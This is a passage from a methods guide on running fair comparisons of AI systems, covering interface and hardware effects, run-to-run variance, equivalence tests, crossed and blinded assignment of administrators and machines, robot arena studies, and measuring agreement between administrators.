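
A team should use one named provider for each system throughout and turn off automatic switching between providers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also advises evaluators to compare early results with scores from the developer or other published evaluations, and to investigate large discrepancies. This can reveal a badly configured model before each administrator spends 80 hours testing it.

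### The administrator's own computer

The administrator's computer rarely affects the model's calculations, but it determines which product the administrator uses. The same model can behave differently in a chat window than through an API, the connection that lets software send requests directly.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families through both the API and the chat interface. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Repeated answers to the same question also matched in correctness slightly more often through the API. For ChatGPT, the accuracy gap was comparable to the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. If administrator 1 used an API and administrator 2 a chat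 window, the resulting gap in scores could be mistaken for a difference between model versions.

The researchers could not confirm that the API and the chat window always used exactly the same version of a model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the interface. Changing the API's system prompt, sampling settings and reasoning settings to match the chat window did not reliably remove the difference in results. A team cannot count on correcting for the interface afterwards, so it should choose the one that matches its question.

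Their precautions are a useful model for administrators who work in chat windows. They gave all accounts with one provider the same subscription and visible settings, switched off chat history and memory, and sent every request from the same network. Each trial began with a fresh browser profile and each question with a new chat. They turned off web search and other tools where possible. They also submitted each question through both routes within seconds, so that a model update could not affect only one of them. A provider could still handle requests differently in hidden ways, such as by testing different versions on different users.

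Three administrators in different cities cannot share a network, and location may affect the results of some probes. A question about prices, opening hours or local law can have a different correct answer in another country, and a chatbot with web search may find different pages. Stating the country in the probe settles which answer is correct. To keep search results from differing, the team can switch off search or, if search is part of the test, run all sessions through the same remote desktop.

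### The machine that hosts the task

A system that only answers questions has no task machine. An *agent*, a system that carries out a task in many steps, may write programs, install software and run tests. All of this needs memory and processing power, so the test is not the same for two agents with different amounts of memory.

In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, measured the size of this effect in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. It used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent completes through a computer's command line. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the most generous had no limit.

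| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | About 6 points above the baseline |

Increasing resources up to three times the recommended amount mainly reduced crashes. The success rate hardly changed because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely reduced infrastructure errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4. Even if every avoided error had become a success, that would explain less than half of the increase. The extra memory also let the agent use methods that had been impossible before.

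The amount of memory can also change which system looks better. In one of the tasks, some models begin by installing several large software libraries, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models do the mathematics with Python's built-in functions and need much less memory. If system A takes the first approach and system B the second, a small machine gives B an advantage. Running both systems on the same small machine would not remove this effect, because it is an interaction between system and machine.

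The effect of extra memory depends on the task. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software, Anthropic tested 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Its staff also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, possibly because the service was slower at busy times, but they have not measured this.

Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed minimum amount of memory for each task and a higher limit at which the computer stops the task. The gap leaves room for brief peaks in memory use. Evaluators should choose the limit so that scores at the minimum and at the limit differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition.

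### Failures in the test environment

Task machines can also fail for simpler reasons, such as a missing file or a blocked connection. Government institutes working together as the International Network ran into several of these problems in their third joint test in 2025, as Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

In the cybersecurity part, two open models, labelled E and F, tried to find a hidden piece of text in each of the 79 tasks of the Intercode benchmark. Each model had ten attempts per task, and both failed task 7 every time. In the attempt the team examined, the agent could not download a file because its virtual machine, a simulated computer, could not find the website's address, although the file opened normally in a browser. The instructions for task 79 referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually called "encrypt.py", and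 this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

To estimate how common such problems were, the team searched the transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". The search flagged 40% of model F's failed attempts and 13% of model E's. These percentages are not the share of failures that the environment caused, for several reasons:

- An agent may see an error message and then fail for an unrelated reason. The researchers point out that the flagged tasks were still solvable in other ways.
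- "Timeout" can also appear when an agent's own program is too slow.
- The search can miss real faults. The wrong file name in task 79 produced the message "No such file or directory", which contains none of the phrases.
- Failed attempts were much longer, with an average of 133 messages against 28 for successful ones under the standard prompt across both cybersecurity benchmarks. A longer transcript has more chances to contain one of the phrases, whatever caused the failure.

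The difference between the two models is also hard to interpret. Both worked in the same environment, but one may have tried more actions that led to errors, or described its errors in words that happened to match the search terms.

A keyword search is still a good way to choose transcripts for a person to read. Before the evaluation, someone should also complete every task on every machine, or at least open the files and web addresses each task requires. If a task turns out to be broken, the team should repair it and rerun it for both systems, or exclude it for both.

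### Allowing for ordinary variation between runs

Even identical machines will rarely produce exactly the same score, because agents vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

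Scores on individual tasks can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over repeated runs. The researchers reset the software to the same state each time, so leftover changes from earlier runs could not explain the difference.

These results put the machine effects in proportion. Suppose identical runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a typical value in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of

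$$\sqrt{1.5^2+1.5^2}\approx 2.1 ,$$

so about one comparison in 20 would show a gap of more than 4 points between two identical machines. A single run on each machine could not reliably detect an effect like Anthropic's 1.54 points on SWE-bench. Anthropic's 6-point spread on Terminal-Bench is as large as the widest range that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs, but chance is an unlikely explanation for it, since the difference between the two extreme settings was statistically significant at the 1% level.

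### Testing whether machines are equivalent

The most direct check is to run a *reference system*, a model that stays fixed throughout the evaluation, on every machine. If it performs about equally well on all of them, a large machine effect is unlikely. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does something similar when it publishes an accuracy index for one open model, gpt-oss-120b, as served by different hosting providers.

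A test that finds no significant difference between machines does not show that they are equivalent, though people often treat it as if it did. Suppose the reference system passes 28 of 40 sessions (70%) on machine 1 and 24 of 40 (60%) on machine 2. An ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.35, but the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 27 points, so machine 1 could easily be 20 points better. The test has too few sessions to rule out a difference that large. With tens of thousands of sessions, even a harmless difference of 1 point would be significant.

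An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two machines is small enough to ignore. The team first chooses a margin, such as 10 points, then runs two one-sided tests. One checks that machine 1 scores less than 10 points above machine 2, and the other that it scores less than 10 points below. If each test uses a 5% significance level, the machines pass when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and 10. The interval from −7 to 27 extends past 10, so machines 1 and 2 fail. Failing means that the data so far do not rule out a difference that matters, not that the machines have been shown to differ.

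The number of sessions depends on how often two sessions, one from each machine, give different results. Call this probability *d* and the margin δ. To have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test when the machines are truly equal, the team needs about

$$n=\frac{d\,(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2}$$

sessions on each machine. The value 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level. The value 1.282 allows each of the two tests a 10% chance of failing, since both must succeed for the machines to pass.

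If the sessions are independent and the reference system has a 70% pass rate on both machines, then *d* is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A margin of 10 points requires about 360 sessions per machine, and halving the margin to 5 points quadruples that to about 1,440. These numbers assume that the machines' true pass rates are equal. If the rates are 2 points apart, a margin of 5 points requires about 2,900 sessions per machine.

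Each of the four machines needs 90 hours to run 360 sessions of 15 minutes, or 360 hours to run 1,440. Few teams could do this by hand. Since this check compares machines, software can send the probes and score the answers overnight, which also keeps differences between administrators out of the comparison.

### Reusing the same probes

Running the same probes on both machines can reduce the number of sessions needed, because a difficult probe is equally difficult for both. Suppose the reference system passes 20 of the 40 probes 95% of the time and the other 20 only 45% of the time. Its average is still 70%, but two sessions with the same probe now disagree in 29.5% of cases instead of 42%.

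| Probes for the reference system | Disagreement between machines | Sessions per machine, 10-point margin | Sessions per machine, 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn separately for each machine | 42% | 360 | 1,440 |
| Same 40 probes: 20 with a 95% pass rate, 20 with 45% | 29.5% | 250 | 1,010 |
| Same 40 probes: 28 with a 95% pass rate, 12 with 12% | 13% | 110 | 450 |

In the last case, three repeats of each probe are enough for a margin of 10 points. The team can estimate *d* in advance by running every probe twice on one machine and counting how often the two results differ. The analysis must compare the machines probe by probe, because treating the results as two unrelated groups would lose the advantage.

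Choosing only very easy probes would reduce the number further, but the check could then miss a faulty machine, since the reference system might pass them anyway. The result also applies only to the probes in the check. If none of them involves a large file, the check cannot show how the machines handle one.

Using scores with more than two possible values can also reduce the number of sessions needed. If a single session's score has a standard deviation of 20 points, as used earlier, a 5-point margin on the 0–100 scale requires about 275 independent sessions per machine instead of 1,440.

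### Choosing the margin and the reference system

The margin should be clearly smaller than the difference between A and B that the team wants to detect. If A runs on one machine and B on another, and the margin is 5 points, differences between the machines could account for most of a 6-point lead. A wider margin is acceptable if each machine runs A and B equally often, because machine effects that are the same for both systems then cancel out.

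Four machines make six pairs to compare. If each pair has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all six pass is lower, so the team needs either more sessions or a wider margin to keep that chance at 80%. Comparing three of the machines only with the fourth takes three tests instead of six, but two machines that are each within 5 points of the fourth could be almost 10 points apart.

The reference system should use the machine in much the same way as A and B do. A small model that only answers questions would run equally well on every computer in the office, but an agent that needs 16 gigabytes of memory might not. Even a similar agent may use fewer of the machine's resources than A does. The team also has to access the reference system the same way as the systems under test. Running an open model through an API won't show whether one administrator's chatbot account has its memory feature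 switched on, so the team still has to check those settings directly.

The safest model for comparing the machines is an open-weight one with a fixed version and settings, since a provider may update a commercial chatbot without notice. The team should run it on all machines over the same period and repeat a smaller set of sessions halfway through and at the end. If the model's score falls on all machines at once, the cause is probably something they share, such as the provider, while a fall on only one suggests a problem with that machine.

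It makes sense to compare the machines' settings before running hundreds of sessions. Software can record the exact prompt that reaches the model, the software versions, the limits on memory and reply length, and the number of technical errors. If machine 2 cuts off replies at half the length machine 1 allows, the team can correct the limit immediately, without a statistical test.

### When the hardware is part of the test

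Whether a machine effect is an administration artefact depends on the claim the team wants to make. If the claim is that A solves more programming tasks than B, a crash caused by too little memory is an artefact. If the claim is that A works better than B on the laptops the company already owns, the same crash is a valid result.

The same applies to providers and chat windows. A hospital that plans to use a model through a particular provider should test it there, with any limits on reply length in place. Someone comparing the models themselves should choose providers without such limits. Claims about what ordinary users experience should be tested in the chat window, even if scores through the API are higher.

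When the hardware is part of what is being tested, the team should specify it as precisely as the model version. If customers use several kinds of machine, the team should test on several and report the results separately. An average could hide that A is better on new computers and B on old ones. It would also depend on how many of each the team happened to own.

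## Assigning administrators and machines to systems

A clear script and well-matched machines reduce the differences in results caused by administrators and machines, but rarely eliminate them. How much the remaining differences distort a comparison between systems depends on who runs which system on which machine. A team can easily change these assignments before the first session, but usually can't correct for bad ones afterwards.

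### Why one administrator and one machine per system is not enough

In the first comparison of A and B, administrator 1 ran A on machine 1 and administrator 2 ran B on machine 2. Even without interactions, the observed gap of 6 points is the sum of three unknown gaps:

$$6 = \text{system gap} + \text{administrator gap} + \text{machine gap} .$$

Many combinations of system, administrator and machine effects could produce system A's 6-point lead over system B. A could be 6 points better, with no difference between the administrators or the machines. B could also be 2 points better, if administrator 1, who tested A, adds 5 points and machine 1, which ran A, adds 3. To divide the 6 points among these effects, the team needs sessions in which the same administrators and machines work with the other system.

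### A plan with four runs

Let a *run* be 40 sessions in which one administrator takes one system through all the probes on one machine. In the following plan, each system meets both administrators and both machines:

| System | Administrator | Machine | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 72 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 68 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 63 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 65 |

The team can now calculate each gap by comparing two averages:

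$$\text{System (A − B)} = \frac{72+68}{2}-\frac{63+65}{2} = 6$$

$$\text{Administrator (1 − 2)} = \frac{72+63}{2}-\frac{68+65}{2} = 1$$

$$\text{Machine (1 − 2)} = \frac{72+65}{2}-\frac{68+63}{2} = 3$$

A consistent difference between the administrators no longer affects the gap between systems, because each administrator ran each system once. The same is true of the machines. The plan takes 160 sessions, or 40 hours.

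But the system gap is still confounded with any interaction between administrators and machines. Suppose machine 1 is administrator 1's usual computer and machine 2 is administrator 2's. Then each administrator ran A on their own computer and B on their colleague's. If people make fewer slips on a computer they know, this arrangement favored A. Similarly, the machine gap of 3 could come from an interaction between system and administrator, and the administrator gap of 1 from an interaction between system and machine.

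The full plan adds the four missing combinations. Suppose they produce the scores 67, 69, 68 and 64:

| System | Administrator 1, machine 1 | Administrator 2, machine 2 | Administrator 1, machine 2 | Administrator 2, machine 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 68 | 67 | 69 |
| B | 68 | 64 | 63 | 65 |

A now leads by 4 points in every column. The four-run plan showed a 6-point gap because it compared A's scores from the first two columns with B's scores from the last two. The other 2 points came from administrators using their own machines, which raises scores by 2 points on average. With all eight runs, this advantage is the same for both systems and cancels out.

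Eight full runs take 320 sessions and 80 hours. The team can get the same protection with 160 sessions by drawing 20 of the 40 probes at random for the original four combinations and using the other 20 for the new ones. Familiar machines then favour A on half the probes and B on the other half.

The other way is for each administrator to run both systems on their own machine, which is convenient when they work in different cities. The first two columns of the table show this arrangement, which also gives a gap of 4 points. If scores differ between the columns, the team cannot tell whether the administrator or the machine caused the difference, but it can still compare A with B. It would need to know the cause if the gap between A and B were very different in the two columns, for example 10 points in one and −2 in the other.

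### Plans for three administrators and four machines

With more people and machines, full crossing becomes expensive. A *Latin square* is a common way to reduce the number of runs. It is a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and once in each column. If the rows are administrators, the columns are machines and the symbols are systems, the four-run plan above is a Latin square with two rows. With a third system, C, three administrators and three machines, the square looks like this:

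| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator 1 | A | B | C |
| Administrator 2 | B | C | A |
| Administrator 3 | C | A | B |

This takes 9 runs instead of 27, but it relies on the assumption that there are no interactions, because any interaction can be mistaken for a difference between systems, administrators or machines.

Two systems cannot fill a grid of three administrators and four machines in this way. The team can instead use two small squares, one with administrators 1 and 2 on machines 1 and 2, and the other with administrators 2 and 3 on machines 3 and 4. Administrator 2 links the squares by working in both.

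Sometimes an administrator cannot use every machine, for instance when the machines are in different offices. A *linked incomplete plan* leaves out some combinations but keeps enough overlap to compare everything. Administrator 1 could use machines 1 and 2, administrator 2 machines 2 and 3, and administrator 3 machines 3 and 4, with each administrator testing both systems on both of their machines. Administrators 1 and 2 can then be compared on machine 2. Comparing machine 1 with machine 4 takes three steps (1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4), each of which adds random error.

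If administrator 1 used machines 1 and 2 and the other two administrators used only machines 3 and 4, the chain would be broken, and no calculation could separate the effect of administrator 1 from the effects of machines 1 and 2. Even an unbroken chain has no extra pairing for checking whether administrators and machines interact. Letting administrator 3 also use machine 1 provides one check, because the team can then compare machines 1 and 3 in two ways. This requires 80 more sessions.

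| Plan for two systems and 40 probes | Sessions | Hours | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full crossing | 960 | 240 | All three kinds of gap and the interactions between any two factors |
| Full crossing, with each system on a different half of the probes in each pairing | 480 | 120 | The same, if the two halves of the probes behave alike |
| Linked chain | 480 | 120 | The system gap. Administrator and machine gaps only if these two do not interact |
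| Two linked Latin squares | 320 | 80 | All three kinds of gap, but only if there are no interactions |
| Each administrator on one machine of their own | 240 | 60 | The system gap. Administrators and machines remain confounded with each other |

In the second plan, each pairing of administrator and machine swaps the halves given to A and B, so that overall both systems get each of the 40 probes equally often. The plans that take less time also base each estimate on fewer sessions. For a team that only wants to know whether A beats B, the last plan is often the best use of time, and the saved hours can go into more probes.

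### Lessons from survey interviewers

Survey researchers faced this problem long before AI evaluations existed. If each interviewer covers one district, a difference between two districts may come from the residents or from the interviewers. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis developed a solution called *interpenetrating subsamples*. The researcher draws several random samples from the same population in the same way and gives each to different interviewers. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the difference probably comes from the interviewers or how they worked.

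Rao quotes a colleague who dated the technique to about 1936 (*On the history of certain early key concepts in Sampling Theory*, 2016). Mahalanobis presented the survey methods of that period to the Royal Statistical Society (*Recent experiments in statistical sampling in the Indian Statistical Institute*, 1946).

The random assignment can be simple. For a fertility survey in Lesotho in 1977, staff listed the households in each area in the order of the fieldwork and numbered them in rotation from 1 to 5 (or 1 to 4 for teams of four). They then randomly assigned each number to an interviewer, who visited the households with that number. An AI team that cannot have every administrator run every probe can divide its probes in the same way, as long as each administrator runs both systems on the probes they receive.

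In Lesotho, a different member of the team also repeated some of the interviews one to four months later. Repeat interviews are hard to interpret because people may remember their earlier answers or their circumstances may have changed. AI evaluations can avoid these problems if the version is fixed and memory is switched off. The system then starts every session afresh, so all three administrators can give it the same probe.

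Later studies crossed interviewers with areas to separate their effects. In the second wave of the British Household Panel Survey, researchers assigned households at random to interviewers within pools of two or three areas. Across 820 variables, the effects of interviewers and areas were about equally large. Together they raised the variance of the results by a median of 80% compared with independent answers. The interviewers were professionals using a standard questionnaire, so a shared script alone does not guarantee that administrators will get the same results.

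Full crossing may not be necessary to separate administrator and machine effects. In simulations reported in *Separating interviewer and area effects using a cross-classified multilevel logistic model* (Vassallo, Durrant and Smith, 2016), about three areas per interviewer were enough for good estimates, and more areas brought little improvement. This supports linked incomplete plans, but it does not mean that three administrators are enough, because the estimates were better when more interviewers shared the work.

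### Random order and back-to-back sessions

A balanced plan can still give a biased comparison if the team runs the sessions in a convenient order. Suppose practice adds 0.1 points to an administrator's score with each session. If sessions 1–40 use A and sessions 41–80 use B, practice raises B's average by 4 points relative to A's, and a true lead of 6 points for A shrinks to 2. The order A, B, B, A cancels out a steady change because each system's session numbers have the same sum (1 + 4 for A and 2 + 3 for B).

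Changes are rarely that steady, and they can also go in the other direction. Researchers who checked health interviews against official records found that interviewers' results began to get worse soon after training, even among experienced interviewers. Random order protects against such changes without the team having to predict their shape.

The simplest method is to run A and B back to back on the same probe, with the same administrator and machine, choosing the order at random but having each system go first equally often. Anything that affects both sessions equally, such as a slow connection that morning, then cancels out when the two are compared.

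When sessions run back to back, the first can influence the second. After seeing A struggle with a probe, the administrator knows which part is difficult and may handle B differently. An average answer may also look worse after an excellent one. Randomising the order stops these effects from consistently favouring one system, and having a separate rater score the transcripts in shuffled order avoids the contrast between neighbouring answers.

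Administrators should also spread their sessions over several days and run both systems each day. In the full plan, each administrator has 320 sessions, which take more than 13 days at 24 sessions a day. If A ran in the first week and B in the second, a busy week at a provider or a change in the administrator's habits could look like a difference between the systems. Running both every day does not remove the effect of an update to A halfway through, but a sudden change in A's scores while those of B and the reference system stay level would help reveal the update.

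The team should generate the whole schedule before the first session and keep to it. If administrators can choose the next probe or system, they may leave the difficult ones for the end of the day.

### Hiding the system's identity

Balanced assignment does not remove the effect of administrators' expectations, because all three may expect the same system to do better. The remedy is *blinding*, which means hiding from them which system is running.

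A colleague or a small program can keep the list that links systems to code names, and one plain window can pass messages to both systems. The administrator then sees only the code name and the replies. The list should stay hidden until the team has finalized all scores, retries and exclusions.

Blinding often fails because the system gives itself away:

| Clue | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| The system mentions its name or developer | Software masks the names on the screen |
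| It has a recognisable style, such as many headings or emoji | The window shows plain text, although the wording may still be recognisable |
| It is noticeably faster or slower | The window holds back every reply until a fixed time has passed |
| Its error messages or tools look different | The window shows the same general message for both systems |
| It keeps one code name, so the administrator learns its habits | The program draws new code names for every probe |

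These changes should affect only the display, and the log should keep the original replies. If the interface is part of the product under test, the administrator has to see it and can't be blinded at that stage. A separate rater can still score transcripts with the systems' names removed.

The team can test the blinding by asking administrators after each session which system they think they used. With two systems, random guessing would give about 20 correct guesses in 40 sessions, and 30 or more would happen by chance about once in 900 times. A high number can also occur without the system's identity leaking, because an administrator who expects A to be better will credit every good answer to A, and will often be right if A is better. Asking for the reason behind each guess helps to distinguish a leak from a correct expectation.

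### RoboArena

Robot evaluations depend heavily on people, who have to arrange the objects, watch each attempt and reset the scene. Robots, lighting and camera positions also vary between laboratories. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions made 612 blind comparisons between seven *policies*, the models that control a robot. All sites used the same type of robot arm, but the researchers did not try to make the laboratories identical.

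Each comparison had the following steps:

1. A central server picked two policies at random and showed the evaluator only the network addresses of the computers that ran them.
2. The evaluator arranged a scene and wrote an instruction for the robot.
3. The two policies attempted the task one after the other, from starting conditions that the evaluator matched as closely as possible.
4. The evaluator gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better policy and explained the choice.

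This is a large version of the plan in which each administrator uses their own machine. The evaluator, robot and task change from one comparison to the next, but within a comparison they are the same for both policies. A standard way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and sets the chance that A beats B to

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}} .$$

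If a good camera position adds the same amount to both policies' abilities, the difference between them does not change. This no longer holds if the camera position helps only one policy, or if the task is so difficult that both fail completely. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for task difficulty and for policies that do better on some tasks than others.

To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, making 4,284 attempts (*rollouts*) in all. The ranking from the paired comparisons matched the full ranking from these attempts more closely than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks did, and it was close after about 100 comparisons. This test favours the new method somewhat, because the 1,224 attempts from the paired comparisons are part of the 4,284, and both rankings come from the same tasks and evaluators.

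In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores, often because the scores were equal but one policy had moved more quickly or confidently. A team that asks only "which was better?" may therefore measure something other than task success. Atreya and colleagues also note that their design makes it hard to study one condition at a time, such as the camera angle. The design compares policies but is poorly suited to measuring how much the evaluators or robots differ.

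### RoboColosseum

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, used the same approach on a much larger scale. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, they collected 5,699 blind paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks and factories. They hired up to 30 full-time operators, who ran the robots, reset the scenes and judged the results. They compared eight systems, five of them specialised robot policies and three of them general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7).

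The researchers tested whether different sites produce the same ranking. They repeatedly split the sites at random into two halves, ranked the systems within each half, and counted how many pairs of systems were in the same order in both rankings.

| Robot | Pairs in the same order | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Franka (research-grade arm) | about 85% | 0.82 |
| Bimanual-YAM (two arms) | about 85% | 0.82 |
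| SO-101 (low-cost arm) | 59% | 0.30 |

Eight systems form 28 pairs, so 59% is about 17 pairs that kept their order, compared with 14 expected by chance. The low figure for SO-101 might mean that results depend on the site, but it could also arise if the systems were close in ability or if each half had too few comparisons. The ranking from all sites together should be more stable than these figures suggest, because each half uses only part of the data.

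On average, random subsets of about 1,123 comparisons put 90% of pairs in the same order as the full data, and subsets of about 4,755 reached 95%. Individual subsets of the same size could differ noticeably. Because the subsets are drawn from the full data, agreement has to approach 100% as they grow, so these figures measure how stable the ranking is, not whether it is correct.

The researchers needed fewer comparisons when they chose pairs of systems whose order was still uncertain. They reached about 90% agreement after 400–500 comparisons, compared with roughly 1,000 when they chose pairs evenly. A team comparing only two systems has just one pair to choose, so it cannot reduce the number of comparisons this way.

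A separate part of the project trained the five specialised policies on 20 set tasks, five for each of four types of robot, and compared the policies' rankings between robots. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.24, no better than the average of 0.25 expected by chance for four unrelated rankings. Much of the disagreement comes from the humanoid robot, on which no policy completed any task. Without it, the published average scores give a W of 0.51, compared with 0.33 expected by chance for three unrelated rankings.

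Each robot had its own tasks in its own places, so the results do not establish that the hardware changed the rankings. The Franka tasks took place in an office in Shenzhen, the humanoid's in homes in Malaysia and most of the others at a university in Singapore. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that robot, task and location were confounded. To isolate the hardware, they would have to run the same tasks on several robots in the same place.

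The rankings after this training are also weak evidence of how reliable the blind comparisons were, because the tasks, policy versions and scoring all differed. The two sets of rankings had correlations of only −0.20 for SO-101, −0.40 for Franka and 0.20 for Bimanual-YAM.

The blinding may also have been incomplete. The general AI models had to contact their providers before every movement and acted much more slowly than the specialised policies, so an operator could probably tell the two kinds apart. This could have affected the 901 comparisons between them, in which the general models made more progress in 394 and the specialised policies in 265, with 242 ties. The general models were also instructed to trust any feedback from the operator during an attempt. If operators ever gave any, it could have helped one kind of system more than the other.

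The paper reports no measure of agreement between operators. Dividing the sites into halves does not provide one, because at most 30 operators covered 124 sites and the same people probably worked in both halves. A habit that all operators shared would also appear in both. Measuring how much the operators differed would require a second operator to repeat some of the comparisons, with the same task and robot, without knowing the first operator's verdict.

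## Measuring agreement between administrators

Balanced assignment keeps steady differences between administrators out of the comparison of A and B, but it doesn't show how large those differences are. Large differences are worth finding because they often indicate a gap in the script or an unclear scoring rule. A team can find them by comparing results that should match and counting how often they do.

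### Three comparisons

What a disagreement means depends on what the team holds fixed.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What can cause a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rater agreement: two raters score the same transcript | The entire session | Scoring |
| Repeatability: one administrator runs a probe twice | System, administrator, machine and rater | The system's randomness, and inconsistency in how this administrator works or this rater scores |
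| Reproducibility: two administrators run the same probe | System, machine and rater | All the causes under repeatability, plus differences between the administrators |

When the team compares two sessions, one rater should score both transcripts. If administrators score their own sessions, the team can't tell from the scores whether a higher one reflects generous marking or help the administrator gave during the session.

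*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* tested a new edition of the American manual of mental disorders. It measured reproducibility by having two clinicians interview the same patient on separate occasions. Psychiatric News quotes Kraemer, one of the researchers, as explaining that this method includes noise from both patients and clinicians.

Repeatability and reproducibility are comparable only if the team measures them in the same way. *Development and cross-cultural testing of the International Depression Symptom Scale (IDSS)* reports both for the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, but uses a different statistic for each. When the same interviewer repeated the questionnaire, the correlation between scores was 0.88. When a different interviewer repeated it, the intraclass correlation, a related measure explained below, was 0.77.

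This looks like an interviewer effect, but the 95% interval for the 0.77 is wide, from 0.53 to 0.89. Repeat interviews also took place after 10 days on average with a different interviewer, compared with 4 days with the same one. For the new depression scale, the corresponding figures were 0.87 and 0.90, so changing the interviewer made no visible difference. An AI team can make the two figures comparable by using one coefficient throughout and mixing same-administrator and different-administrator repeats over the same days.

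### How randomness limits agreement

Suppose a system passes a probe 70% of the time. Two sessions agree if both pass or both fail, which has a probability of

$$0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58 .$$

Two identical sessions therefore agree only 58% of the time, even if one administrator runs both without error on the same machine. If administrators 1 and 2 agree on 58% of such probes, that does not mean that either made a mistake.

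Probes with uncertain outcomes are common. On 57% of the Intercode tasks that Seah and colleagues used in the third joint test, one model passed some of its ten attempts and failed others. The other model did so on 49% of the tasks.

As in the machine checks, probes of mixed difficulty raise this limit. If half of them have a pass rate of 95% and the other half 45%, identical sessions agree 70.5% of the time. A team rarely knows these pass rates in advance, so it needs repeat sessions by the same administrator as a baseline.

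Even with a baseline, agreement is a weak test for a steady difference between administrators. For one probe, let the system's chance of passing be $p_1$ with administrator 1 and $p_2$ with administrator 2. Their sessions disagree with probability

$$p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)=\frac{2p_1(1-p_1)+2p_2(1-p_2)}{2}+(p_1-p_2)^2 .$$

The fraction on the right is the average rate at which each administrator's own repeats disagree. The difference between the administrators' pass rates adds only its square to the rate at which they disagree with each other. If the system passes 80% of the time with administrator 1 and 60% with administrator 2, repeats by the same administrator disagree 40% of the time on average, and sessions by different administrators disagree 44% of the time. The 20-point difference in pass rates lowers agreement by only 4 points. With 40 probes, the standard error of an agreement rate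 is about 8 points, so the team would probably miss a drop that small.

Comparing the administrators' average pass rates works better here than measuring agreement, since a 20-point gap is about two standard errors with 40 probes per administrator. Agreement is more useful for detecting differences that cancel out in the averages. Suppose the pass rate on half of the probes is 90% with administrator 1 and 50% with administrator 2, and the rates are reversed on the other half. The averages are equal, but agreement is 16 points below the baseline.

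### Exchanging transcripts

When administrators score their own sessions, they can separate scoring from administration by exchanging transcripts:

1. Each administrator runs the same probes on both systems, using the same machine or an equal mix of machines.
2. A colleague or a program removes the names of the administrator, machine and system, and shuffles the transcripts.
3. Every administrator scores all the transcripts, including their own, without seeing anyone else's scores.
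4. The team arranges the average scores by who ran the sessions and who scored them.

With 20 probes, two systems and three administrators, there are 120 transcripts. At three minutes each, scoring them takes six hours per person. The results might look like this:

| Sessions run by | Scored by 1 | Scored by 2 | Scored by 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator 1 | 73 | 69 | 68 | 70 |
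| Administrator 2 | 70 | 66 | 65 | 67 |
| Administrator 3 | 71 | 67 | 66 | 68 |

Without the exchange, the team would have only the scores administrators gave their own sessions: 73, 66 and 66. Administrator 1 appears to get 7 points more from the systems than administrator 2. The rows show that 3 of these points come from the sessions, and the columns show that the other 4 come from administrator 1's more generous scoring. Administrators 2 and 3 appear identical because administrator 3 gets 1 point more from the systems but scores 1 point more strictly.

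If there is a gap between columns, the team should clarify the scoring criteria and can then re-score the old transcripts. If the rows differ by more than chance would explain, the team should check whether people followed the script differently, and it may have to repeat sessions.

Administrators can recognise their own follow-up questions even when names are removed, though waiting a week or two before scoring makes this less likely. If they favour their own work, the scores on the diagonal of the table will be higher than expected from the rest of the row and column. If three scores per transcript take too long, each transcript can go to two of the three people, and a many-facet Rasch model can estimate how strict each person is from the incomplete table.

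### Coefficients for pass-or-fail results

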